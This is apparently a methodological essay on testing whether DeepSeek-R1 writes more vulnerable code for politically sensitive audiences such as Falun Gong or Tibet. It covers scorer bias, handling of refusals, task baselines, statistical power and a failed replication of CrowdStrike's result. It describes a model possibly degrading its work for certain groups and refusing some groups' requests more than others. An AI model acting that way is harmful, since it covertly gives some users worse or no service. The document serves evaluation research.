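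A larger log won't help if other audiences never send such requests. The tester could write some, for example by asking for the same censorship tool on behalf of Finnish journalists, and go back to comparing results across labels on a fixed task. If no neutral audience could plausibly want the software, adjusting the suspect model's results cannot separate bias against the audience from the difficulty of the task.

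## Score the code blind and account for refusals

Vulnerability scores can differ between audiences even when the tasks are identical. The judge, usually another language model, may rate equally secure code more harshly when it is for a dissident group. Some requests also produce no code to score, which can skew the comparison.

### How a scorer can create a gap

A scorer's sensitivity is the share of vulnerable programs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of secure programs that it passes. In an invented example, 20% of a model's programs are vulnerable, whether they are for a football club or a dissident group. The scorer's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 92% for the club and only 85% for the dissidents, perhaps because it treats harmless shortcuts as flaws when lives might depend on the code.

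| | Football club | Dissident group |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable and flagged | 18.0% (90% of 20%) | 18.0% (90% of 20%) |
| Secure but flagged | 6.4% (8% of 80%) | 12.0% (15% of 80%) |
| Measured vulnerability rate | 24.4% | 30.0% |

The false gap of 5.6 points is larger than the 4.4 points that naming Tibet may have added in CrowdStrike's test. An overall accuracy check wouldn't reveal this gap, because the scorer is right 89% of the time. CrowdStrike checked its judge on 85 responses, too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate for each of the 121 label configurations. CrowdStrike also doesn't say whether the judge could see the labels.

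A scorer that makes errors at the same rate for every label can't create a gap where none exists. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) explains that equal errors only rescale a real gap. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so with 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.2.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found signs of unequal errors in a test that didn't involve code. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then received different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer marked whether each answer made an unsupported claim. Its F1 score was 0.92 overall, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt, though the samples were small enough for chance to explain that range. On 300 matched cases, by the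 scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt. When another language model rescored the same answers, the increase was only 2.3 points. Chance alone would not easily explain the 7-point difference, but no human checked which scorer was right.

### Whether judges react to the words around the code

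Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models to review identical code while changing only the text around it. In one experiment, the prompt described the code's author as either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. The five open-weight models caught an average of 18 percentage points more of the flaws in C and C++ code when told that a junior developer had written it. They also flagged about 19 points more of the secure programs, so they had become more willing to flag code but no better at telling secure code from flawed code. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted much less, and slightly in the opposite direction.

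All eight models reacted to a statement about what was at stake. They caught about 25 points more flaws when the prompt warned that a missed flaw could cause a serious breach than when it said that recognizing safe code would prevent delays. Almost all of this difference came from the statement about delays, which made the models more lenient. With the breach warning, they caught about as many flaws as with a neutral prompt.

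These experiments didn't vary the audience, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of a label such as "for a dissident group". They suggest a reassuring label could distort the scores as much as an alarming one. Several of CrowdStrike's labels name well-known security companies, and a judge that saw them might have trusted the code too much.

Judges are also sensitive to other cues. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code. A distracting addition to the prompt reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy on one task from 77% to 63%, although the code was the same. Using a better judge helps only partly. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the smallest judge changed its verdict 32% of the time when the order of two answers was swapped, and the strongest group still did so 12% to 15% of the time.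 Majority voting among copies of one judge doesn't solve the problem either, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

### Removing the audience before scoring

The simplest remedy is to keep the audience hidden from the scorer. The tester gives the judge the code without the original prompt, deletes the comments and replaces any names that reveal the audience. For example, these lines

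```
# Member portal for the Uyghur Cultural Association
def uyghur_member_login(email, password):
```

become

```
def org_member_login(email, password):
```

The tester should also replace names in page titles, sample data and web addresses, then run the program to make sure it still works.

Comments can reveal the audience without naming it. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, about a third of Gemini's responses contained text in the persona's native language, although the prompts were in English.

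Comments also influence judges directly. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o identified 63% of the Python programs that gave wrong answers, but only 51% after the researchers added a comment saying the code was correct. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research suggesting that deleting comments works better than telling the judge to ignore them. It also cites a test of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on the most advanced models.

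However, renaming variables can make incorrect code harder to recognize. When Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with random strings of 24 letters, Gemini 2.0 Flash recognized 52% of the incorrect Python programs instead of 64%. The tester should therefore change as little as possible and apply the same replacements in every condition, including placebo labels and no label.

The judge also needs one rubric for each task, written before anyone sees the results. It should consist of specific questions, such as "Can a visitor who has not logged in open the admin page?", because a general scale leaves more room for the judge's standards to shift. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges differently worded versions of the same instructions. The judges were least consistent when they rated summaries of articles from 1 to 5. CrowdStrike also had its judge use a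 scale of 1 to 5, and didn't specify in its report which scores counted as vulnerable. If many programs were close to the cut-off, a slightly stricter judge could have changed the rate of vulnerable code considerably.

A test of the model should give the same code the same score, whoever the code is for. A flaw in a dissident group's website can be more serious because a leak could lead to arrests, and that is a good reason to fix it first. But the extra danger comes from the group's situation, so the tester can discuss it separately.

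Blinding can't always hide who a program is for. If the model added encrypted messaging only for the dissidents, the scorer may guess the group from that feature, and deleting it would change the program under test. The tester therefore also needs to measure the scorer's errors for each label.

### Planting known flaws

To measure the scorer's sensitivity, the tester copies some of the secure programs written under each label. The tester plants a known flaw in each copy, such as a missing login check on an admin page, and mixes the copies with the other programs. The share of flawed copies that the scorer catches is its sensitivity to that kind of flaw under that label. The planted flaws should resemble the ones models make, since obvious flaws would overstate the scorer's sensitivity.

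In the invented example, the scorer caught 90% of the planted flaws for both audiences, and the false gap came from false alarms. Testing with planted flaws alone would not have exposed the problem. The tester therefore also has to include the unbroken copies, after a person has confirmed they are secure, and count how many the scorer flags.

A tester would need to check about 320 secure programs for each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 8% and 15%. Crayton gives 292 per prompt for a 10-point difference between rates of around 20% to 30%.

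If the errors do differ, the tester can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a standard method:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the dissident group, this gives (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1), which is the correct 20%. But each label needs its own error rates. If the tester used the average specificity of 88.5% for both audiences, the correction would increase the false gap from 5.6 to 7.1 points.

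The error rates also have to be measured precisely. When Crayton corrected one comparison using 48 checked responses per prompt, the corrected gap was 3.2 points, but the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from about −15 to +20. Blinding the judge takes less work than measuring its bias well enough to remove it afterwards.

### What different scorers miss

Static analysers search code for known bad patterns without running it. They follow fixed rules, so the word "Uyghur" in the code doesn't bias their results. But they miss many flaws. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two popular analysers with human reviewers on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. The reviewers checked each program for one particular weakness and found it in 39% of them.

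| | Programs flagged | Share of vulnerable programs caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 20% | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 40% | 54% | 52% |

Semgrep's overall rate is almost the same as the reviewers', but only because its roughly 200 false alarms offset a similar number of missed flaws. By these figures, either tool would show a true gap of 10 points between two audiences as only about 2.3 points. A tester who found no significant gap could easily have overlooked a real one.

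Language models can look for flaws that no rule covers. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a small model trained as a judge did much better than static analysers on 142 Python programs labelled by people. However, a judge that only reads the code doesn't observe how the code behaves when run, so it can miss flaws and raise false alarms (*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, 2026).

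Exploit tests run the program and attack it. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, and it may reveal one that a static analyser missed. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) set out to measure how much static analysers miss in this way. But exploit tests find only the flaws that somebody wrote an attack for, and they can't test a program that doesn't start.

| Scorer | What it tends to miss | How its errors could differ by label |
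|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Flaws that become apparent only when the program runs | It reacts to names, comments or other signs of the audience |
| Static analyser | Flaws that its rules don't describe | The label changes the language or framework, and the rules cover one better than another |
| Exploit test | Flaws that no attack targets | The label adds features that the attacks don't reach, or makes more programs fail to start |

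Exploit tests work well for measuring the direct effect of a label, because the tester can write attacks on the specified features and run them on every program. Measuring the total effect also requires examining the features that the model added, which usually takes a blinded judge or a human reviewer. If exploit tests and a blinded judge both find a gap on the specified features, the gap is less likely to be due to an error in one scorer.

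### Choosing what to count

Even with perfect scoring, the result can depend on the unit of measurement. In this invented example, a model writes 100 programs with a label and 100 without. The labelled programs are much longer, mostly because of extra page text and error messages.

| | No label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Security-relevant decisions | 400 | 500 |
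| Flaws | 24, of which 10 serious | 40, of which 5 serious |
| Programs with at least one flaw | 20% | 30% |
| Flaws per decision | 6% | 8% |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Severity score per program | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The label seems to make the code worse if you count vulnerable programs or flaws per decision, but better if you count flaws per line. The labelled programs also do better on the severity score, which counts a serious flaw as five minor ones. If a serious flaw counted as four minor ones, the labelled programs would do slightly worse, with a score of 0.55 compared to 0.54.

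Flaws per line is the least useful unit, because padding the code lowers it. The share of programs with at least one flaw is a natural measure of the total effect, because an attacker may need only one. But this share has little room to rise when almost every program is already vulnerable. If a program has ten independent decisions and the label raises the error rate for each from 25% to 35%, the share of vulnerable programs rises only from 94% to 99%.

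Flaws per decision avoids that problem and fits the direct effect, as long as the tester counts only decisions the specification requires. Severity scores add useful detail, but their weights are partly subjective. Testers should choose the main unit and any weights before they see the results, and publish the counts so that others can apply different weights.

### Refusals

When a model refuses to write code for an audience, there is no program to score, and the way testers count refusals can change the result. In an invented example, a model answers 100 prompts without a label, and 19 of the programs are vulnerable. With a label, it refuses 45 of the prompts, the rate CrowdStrike found for Falun Gong, and 15 of the 55 programs it writes are vulnerable. The vulnerable share rises from 19% to 27% if testers leave out the refusals, but falls to 15% if they count all 100 prompts.

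| Treatment of the 45 refusals | Vulnerability rate with the label | Change from 19%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 27% (15 of 55) | +8 |
| Count them as secure | 15% (15 of 100) | −4 |
| Count them as vulnerable | 60% (60 of 100) | +41 |

Leaving refusals out compares the 55 prompts answered with the label to all 100 answered without it, and the 55 may be harder. If 15 of the 19 vulnerable programs written without a label came from those 55 prompts, the rate for them was 27% with or without the label, and the label made no difference to security. If all 19 came from them, the rate without the label was 35%, and the code was more secure with it.

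Counting refusals as secure is worse, because a model could get a perfect security score by refusing everyone. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in tests for prejudice. A small Llama model refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans with mental health conditions, but only 20 of the 60 corresponding prompts about Americans. Most of the scorers that could distinguish between responses treated refusals as unbiased, so including refusals lowered the measured bias against North Koreans, even though the model refused more of the prompts about them.

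The best remedy is to compare only the tasks that the model answered both with and without the label. In the example, the tester would count how many of the 55 prompts produced vulnerable code without the label. If each task was run several times, the tester can calculate its rate of vulnerable code from the answered runs and then weight all tasks equally. The result covers only tasks that the model answered for both audiences, so the tester should list the excluded tasks.

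Recording refusals for each task shows how much they change the mix of tasks being scored. If the model refuses about 45% of the runs on every task, the mix stays roughly the same. But if it refuses every request for a database and none for a calculator, the remaining runs test a different set of tasks.

Refusals can bias the comparison even within a single task. CrowdStrike found that R1 often planned a detailed answer for Falun Gong, sometimes noting that the group was sensitive, before it refused. If the label affected R1 most in the runs that ended in refusal, testers could score only the less affected runs, and leaving out refusals would make the label's effect look too small.

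Worst-case bounds show how much the missing programs could matter. In the example, if the model had answered all 100 prompts, between 15 and 60 of the programs would have been vulnerable, so the effect of the label could be anything from −4 to +41 points. The label may still have an effect, but with bounds this wide, the claim that it does depends on an assumption about the refused prompts.

The same calculation weakens the most extreme figure from CrowdStrike's test, the 42.1% rate of vulnerable code for control systems run by the Islamic State. According to Tom's Hardware, R1 refused 61% of the requests for that group. If the refusal rate was the same for control systems, R1 answered only 39% of those requests, and the 42.1% must be a share of the answers. On that assumption, R1 produced vulnerable code for about 16% of all the requests, and the rate without refusals could have been anywhere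 from 16% to 77%. That range includes the 22.8% reported for control systems in general.

A refusal also counts as a result, since the user gets no code. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside answer quality. They also suggest a separate category for partial refusals, which in a coding test might include a program that leaves out the messaging feature or a plan without any code.

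Testers should also check how they identify refusals. An early version of Kashif and colleagues' filter looked for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals written with a curly one. The error reduced the apparent difference in refusal rates between the two nationalities from 76% to 15%.

Reference models need the same treatment because they may refuse different groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini all refused harmful requests more often for some nationalities and religions than for others. CrowdStrike says that Western models almost always wrote code for Falun Gong, so the models it compares answered different sets of prompts.

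### Missing programs in a large study of personas

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* found no pattern by persona in the security of code written by Gemini and GPT-OSS. It tested 18 personas, which combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience. Each model attempted all 1,055 problems once per persona and once without one. The researchers checked the code for security flaws with Bandit, a static analyser for Python.

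Bandit found 40 issues in about 20,000 programs from Gemini, all minor. It found 916 in the 16,117 programs from GPT-OSS, all but eight of them minor. GPT-OSS's programs had 48 issues without a persona and between 34 and 71 with each of the 18 personas. If the issues were independent, at least one persona would reach 71 by chance only about 2% of the time. But a few programs with several issues each could easily explain that count, and the study doesn't report which persona had it.

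The result is weak evidence about websites or payment systems, because the problems were algorithm puzzles. A program that solves one typically reads some numbers, calculates an answer and prints it, without storing passwords or serving web pages. Gemini's 40 issues are about two per persona, so the study would probably not have detected it if one persona had doubled the rate. The study also reports an issue rate of 5.7% for GPT-OSS, but this is the number of issues divided by the number of programs, so the share of programs with an issue may be lower.

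GPT-OSS also failed to finish 3,928 of its 20,045 responses, usually because its reasoning exceeded the length limit. Three-quarters of the unfinished responses were for hard problems. The condition without a persona had 275 unfinished responses, compared with 177 to 228 for each persona. The programs that Bandit examined therefore came from a somewhat different mix of problems in each condition, and the mix was probably easier without a persona.

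The missing responses matter more for the study's finding that GPT-OSS solved more problems with every persona. Its average score was 41.2% with a persona and 36.7% without, a difference of 4.5 points, but these figures appear to count missing responses as failures. By my reconstruction, GPT-OSS solved 51.0% of the problems it answered with a persona and 49.6% of those it answered without one, a difference of only 1.4 points. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the first treats unfinished responses as wrong answers and the second raises the model's score when it fails to finish the hardest problems. A fairer estimate would compare each persona with the neutral prompt only on the problems that GPT-OSS finished under both.

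## Set a baseline for each task and test against it

Comparing a label with the neutral prompt on the same problems does more than deal with missing programs. It also keeps differences in difficulty between tasks out of the result. The tester proceeds in five steps:

1. Run each task many times with no audience label. The share of vulnerable programs is the task baseline.
2. Drop or rewrite any task with a baseline close to 0% or 100%.
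3. Run the remaining tasks again without a label, with each sensitive label and with placebo labels.
4. For each task, subtract the rate without a label from the rate with the label.
5. Average these changes over all the tasks, giving each task equal weight.

The tester then checks whether the sensitive label's average change is larger than the placebos'. Here are invented results for three tasks and two labels, "for a trade union" and "for a church":

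| Task | No label | Trade union | Change in points | Church | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event calendar | 10% | 20% | +10 | 10% | 0 |
| File upload | 30% | 40% | +10 | 30% | 0 |
| Member login | 50% | 60% | +10 | 80% | +30 |
| Average | 30% | 40% | +10 | 40% | +10 |

The login's rate is 40 points above the calendar's both with no label and with the union label, so subtracting the no-label column from the union column removes those 40 points. A tester who compared the union's login with an unlabelled calendar would find a gap of 50 points instead of 10.

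Both labels raise the average by 10 points, but the union label makes the code worse on every task, while the church label affects only the login task. The average doesn't show this difference, so the tester should also publish the change for each task.

Subtraction doesn't remove the effect of features that the model adds because of the label. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two coding tools build 100 web applications, each with and without a paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph mentioned measures such as password hashing and secure session cookies. In 38 pairs, the specification involved no users or accounts, but the tools still included a login or session package in 36 applications when the prompt contained the paragraph, compared with 17 when it didn't.

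A task's difficulty also must be the same in the labelled and unlabelled runs. One of the tools Andročec used went through ten software releases during the experiment. Because Andročec generated the two versions of each application back to back, 196 of the 200 pairs came from the same release. A tester who ran all the unlabelled prompts in March and the labelled ones in April could mistake the effect of an update for the effect of a label.

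### Choosing tasks with room to change

If every program for a task is already vulnerable, a label can't raise the rate. In Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's test, scanners flagged all 25 programs that models wrote from the neutral prompt for loading saved data. The rate with sector prompts was 88%, but no prompt could have raised it above the neutral prompt's 100%.

A task with a 0% baseline can still reveal a harmful label if the effect is large. A few such tasks are worth keeping, because a label that makes normally safe code dangerous would be an important discovery.

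As with matching, the tester should use separate runs to choose the tasks and to measure the effect. Suppose a task's true rate of vulnerable programs is 10%, and the tester drops any task that produces none in ten runs. When the tester keeps this task, its measured rate averages 15%, because the tester has excluded the results of zero. If the tester reused those runs as the baseline, a harmless label would seem to make the code 5 percentage points safer.

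Tasks of suitable difficulty can be hard to find. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested how personas affect code, with a plan to check the difficulty of its 12 tasks before the main run. Both models passed nearly all the tests on fair tasks, and only artificially tricky tasks would have changed that. The researchers went ahead with average scores of 92% and 97% without a persona, and acknowledged that their test could not have shown a persona improving the code.

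### From the changes to a test

Let Δₜ be the change on task *t*, and let *T* be the number of tasks. The estimated effect *D* and its standard error are

D = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T) ÷ T

standard error = s ÷ √T

where *s* is the standard deviation of the changes, a measure of how much they differ from task to task. Dividing *D* by the standard error gives *z*, as before. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired method whenever two sets of results cover the same questions.

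In the invented table, the union's changes are all the same, so their standard error is zero. The church's changes have a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which gives a standard error of 10 points and a *z* of only 1. The same average is strong evidence of a general effect for one label and very weak evidence for the other. (In a real test every cell would contain some noise, and three tasks would be far too few.)

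This standard error is clustered by task, so all runs of one task count as a single observation. If several tasks share a template or come from the same software project, the tester should treat the group as one observation. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that ignoring the groups made the standard error three times too small.

Resampling is another way to estimate the uncertainty. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) tested 12 coding tasks, each with three wordings and 30 programs per wording. The researchers then drew 12 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and drew three wordings for each, keeping the 30 programs for a wording together. They did this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the answer depends on the choice of tasks and wordings.

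### Odds ratios

A rise of 10 points is a doubling for the calendar but only a fifth more for the login. Many researchers therefore compare odds, the number of vulnerable programs divided by the number of secure ones. For each task, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of vulnerable and secure programs with the label, *c* and *d* the corresponding numbers without it, and *n* the total. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines the tasks:

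OR = Σ(a × d ÷ n) ÷ Σ(b × c ÷ n)

Σ means the sum over the tasks. A result of 1 means the label makes no difference, and a higher result means it makes vulnerable code more likely. With 100 runs in each cell of the invented table, the odds ratio is 1.65 for the union and 1.75 for the church. Pooling all three tasks before calculating the odds gives 1.56 for both, because pooling tasks of very different difficulty usually brings the odds ratio closer to 1 than it is within the tasks.

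Tasks that stay at 0% or 100% add nothing to either sum, so the odds ratio depends only on the other tasks. The method also assumes that the label has the same odds ratio on every task. *An easy approach to the Robins-Breslow-Greenland variance estimator* derives the usual standard error, which treats every run as independent.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's results show how much the choice of test can matter. When they pooled the nine tasks, the difference between neutral and sector prompts had a p-value of 0.24, meaning that a difference at least this large would have a 24% chance of occurring if the prompts had no effect. When they compared programs only within each task, using the Mantel–Haenszel approach, the p-value fell to 0.044. But the changes in the nine tasks, calculated from their published rates, average −2.5 points with a standard error of 2.1, which gives a p-value of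 about 0.25.

The within-task test is good evidence that the sector prompts changed the code on at least some of these nine tasks. The average of the nine changes is a better guide to other tasks, but it is weak evidence that the prompts would have an effect on them. The rate fell on two tasks, rose on one and stayed at zero on six.

### A model in which the effect can vary

A logistic model can estimate the average effect of a label and how much that effect varies:

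log(pₜ ÷ (1 − pₜ)) = αₜ + (β + bₜ) × x

- pₜ is the probability that a program for task *t* is vulnerable.
- x is 1 with the label and 0 without it.
- αₜ is the task's own baseline, expressed as the logarithm of its odds.
- β is the average effect of the label, and e^β is the corresponding odds ratio.
- bₜ is the difference between the label's effect on task *t* and the average effect.

With only a few runs per task, estimating every αₜ separately exaggerates β. One solution is to treat the baselines as random draws from a common distribution. Another is conditional logistic regression, which removes the baselines from the calculation, as *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* explains.

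Leaving out bₜ can make weak evidence look very strong. Salomon and colleagues tested whether personas' effect on code correctness differed between two models. Their planned analysis had a term for each task but assumed that a persona had the same effect on every task, and it gave a p-value of about 0.00000004. When they clustered the results by task, the p-value was 0.116. A test based on 12 tasks is unreliable, so this doesn't show that the models responded in the same way. But the tiny p-value depended on treating the five runs of each task as nearly as informative as five new tasks.

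Andročec found a milder version of the same problem. The security paragraph reduced the number of flaws that scanners reported by about a third, but it raised the odds that a reported flaw was severe, mainly because the tools installed more packages. The odds ratio was about 1.7 in both analyses. Its 95% interval was 1.53 to 1.91 in a model with a term for each application, and 1.23 to 2.40 with clustering by application. The second interval is three times as wide on a logarithmic scale, as you would expect from about a ninth of the data.

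### Why five runs are not five tasks

Five runs of a login task show how often the model gets that task wrong, but they show little about how often it would get a payment form wrong. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for treating a model's responses as if they came from independent participants.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction for a single rate:

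effective number of responses = actual number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of responses per task. The correlation ρ is 0 if responses to the same task are no more alike than responses to different tasks, and 1 if responses to the same task are always the same. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. The correlation was only 0.17, but the data held about as much information as 1,700 independent responses.

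In the earlier invented example with 40 tasks at 5% and ten at 75%, ρ is about 0.5. Five runs of each task give 250 responses, but these estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 80 independent responses would.

Pairing recovers much of this loss. If the 50 tasks happen to include too many hard ones, the rates with and without the label both go up, and the difference between them may hardly change. But if the label affects some tasks much more than others, pairing can't compensate for that, and the test needs more tasks.

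### How many responses a test needs

For independent responses, the number needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the true rates without and with the label. The figure of 1.96 is the *z* required for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To distinguish CrowdStrike's 19% from its 27.2%, a tester needs about 410 responses per condition. With the 250 reconstructed earlier, the chance of detecting a true difference of that size is about 59%.

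Testing many labels requires more responses. The Bonferroni correction, which raised the required *z* to about 3.5 earlier, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, a tester needs about 1,000 responses per condition. With only 250 responses per condition, the chance of detection would be about 9%.

Holm's method is slightly more powerful and controls false positives just as well. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5% ÷ 120 and the second with 5% ÷ 119, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single statistical model for comparing many AI models on shared questions, and a tester could use the same structure to compare many labels.

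Choosing a few comparisons in advance helps even more. A tester who names six sensitive labels beforehand and treats the rest as exploratory needs about 630 responses per condition instead of 1,000.

Extra runs without a label are also worthwhile, because every comparison uses them. With 250 responses for each label, increasing the number without a label from 250 to 2,500 raises the chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% in a single comparison from 59% to 80%. For 120 labels, this adds only 2,250 responses to a total of about 30,000. The same applies to placebo labels, which the tester can pool if they give similar results.

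The baseline matters too. CrowdStrike's two rates correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.6. If a label had that odds ratio at every baseline, the effect would be easiest to detect near the middle of the scale:

| Rate without the label | Rate with the label | Change in points | Responses needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 1.1 | about 3,000 |
| 19% | 27.2% | 8.2 | about 410 |
| 50% | 61.4% | 11.4 | about 290 |
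| 85% | 90.0% | 5.0 | about 670 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 0.7 | about 4,700 |

Miller's formula shows how pairing and clustering change these numbers:

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [τ² + (v₀ + v₁) ÷ K] ÷ δ²

*T* is the number of tasks, *K* is the number of runs per task in each condition, and δ is the average change to detect. τ is the standard deviation of the label's true effect across tasks. v₀ is the average within-task value of p(1 − p) without the label, and v₁ is the same average with it.

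In the invented mix of easy and hard tasks, v₀ and v₁ add up to about 0.18 if the label raises the overall rate from 19% to 27.2%. The corresponding sum for independent responses is 0.35, so pairing roughly halves the number of responses needed if the label has the same effect everywhere. The table shows what happens if it doesn't:

| Typical variation in the label's effect (τ) | Five runs per task | Twenty runs per task |
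|---|---|---|
| None | 42 tasks, 210 responses | 11 tasks, 220 responses |
| 10 points | 54 tasks, 270 responses | 23 tasks, 460 responses |
| 20 points | 89 tasks, 445 responses | 58 tasks, 1,160 responses |

The response counts are per condition. If the effect typically varies by 20 points across tasks, the test needs at least 47 tasks, however many times each is run. Variation of that size is plausible, since rewording a prompt can make one task safer and another more dangerous. With 120 comparisons, the requirement in the last row rises from 89 tasks to about 215. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually write more tasks instead of rerunning the same ones.

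### The attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding during MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They describe four approaches in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*.

They began with a small version of CrowdStrike's experiment, using two of its prominent trigger phrases and a control phrase. They ran 20 tasks five times with each phrase, for 100 responses per condition. A language model scored the code from 1 to 5, and they counted code that scored 3 or more as vulnerable. They noticed no difference between the triggers and the control.

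They then replaced the scale with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code was vulnerable to SQL injection, and again saw no noticeable difference.

Next they tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. They used problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and their own problems modeled on SWE-bench, a benchmark for fixing bugs in real software. R1 solved them normally, even with far more provocative prompts than CrowdStrike's. One prompt described a Falun Gong company that made control software for water treatment plants, promoted Falun Gong ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. R1 started refusing only when the researchers added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

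Finally, they ran the two triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests by Meta and CrowdStrike that uses static analysis instead of a language-model judge. They found no noticeable difference there either.

Besides the missing details of CrowdStrike's design, Kroiz and Singh mention that neither had a background in security, which might have helped them write the judge's instructions. Their post doesn't give the rates for each condition.

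### The 85% baseline

A reader of the published data noticed that in one experiment R1's code was vulnerable about 85% of the time without any trigger, and suspected that the tasks were too hard or that the scorer was flagging safe code. Kroiz agreed that either was possible and said he had tried several versions of the tasks and of the judge's instructions without finding a better one.

The reader then went through R1's unlabelled responses and concluded that the code really was insecure. Many tasks seemed designed to have both a safe and an unsafe solution. One asked for a function that looks up a user by name in a database, and another for a page that displays the visitor's search term. The reader also suggested a separate rubric for each task, but Kroiz pointed out that the yes-or-no questions already did much the same. In the end, the reader thought the method was fine and that the triggers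 might make R1's code slightly worse.

CrowdStrike reported a baseline of 19% for the same model. The two teams used different tasks and judges, and perhaps different cut-offs for vulnerable code, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the gap. But a test with an 85% baseline has much less room to show harm. From that baseline, the 43% relative increase CrowdStrike reported would take the rate above 100%.

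### What the null result can show

The following reconstruction assumes that the experiment with the 85% baseline had 100 independent responses per condition. An odds ratio of 1.6 would raise the rate from 85% to about 90%. The standard error of the difference would be

√((0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 100) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

The expected rise is therefore barely larger than the standard error. Even if CrowdStrike was right, Kroiz and Singh would have found a significant rise only about 19% of the time.

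The chance of detecting an effect may have been even lower, because Kroiz and Singh compared the triggers with a control phrase instead of no phrase. On the earlier reading of CrowdStrike's figures, naming Tibet raised the rate for control systems from 22.8% to 27.2%, an odds ratio of about 1.27. The same odds ratio would raise a rate of 85% only to 88%, a change the test would have detected less than 10% of the time.

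Under other assumptions, the test would have been more likely to detect an effect. The odds ratio of 1.6 comes from pooled rates, and the ratio within tasks may be higher. In the invented mix of easy and hard tasks, the odds ratio within each task must be about 2.6 to raise the overall rate from 19% to 27.2%. If all 20 of Kroiz and Singh's tasks had a baseline of 85%, that ratio would raise the rate to about 94%, and they would have had roughly an even chance of detecting the increase. Pairing the results by task could have improved that chance somewhat.

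The CyberSecEval test covered far more prompts. If each sample ran once in each condition and the rates were the same as CrowdStrike's, the test would have detected the difference about 64% of the time with perfect scoring. But if the scoring were as inaccurate as CodeQL and Semgrep were in the comparison with human reviewers, the 8.2-point difference would shrink to about 1.9 points, roughly half the standard error.

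The replication's results could mean that the effect is absent or too small to matter. Four different approaches found no effect, and the general coding tests are hard to reconcile with the idea that R1 does worse work of every kind for groups that China dislikes. The results could also mean that R1 has a bias of about the size CrowdStrike reported, but these tests could not detect it. For security flaws, the results fit both explanations equally well, so the replication should lower confidence in CrowdStrike's finding only a little.

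To show that an effect is absent, a tester has to rule out every effect large enough to matter. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), which tests code written for existing projects, treated differences of 3 points or more as practically relevant. Its pilot run suggested that the full test would have 80% power only for differences of 5.6 points or more, so the researchers warn that a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. When testing a label, the tester could set limits of −3 and +3 points in advance and claim that the label makes no practical difference only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between them. Even if Kroiz and Singh's rates had been 85% in both conditions, the interval would have run from about −10 to +10 points.

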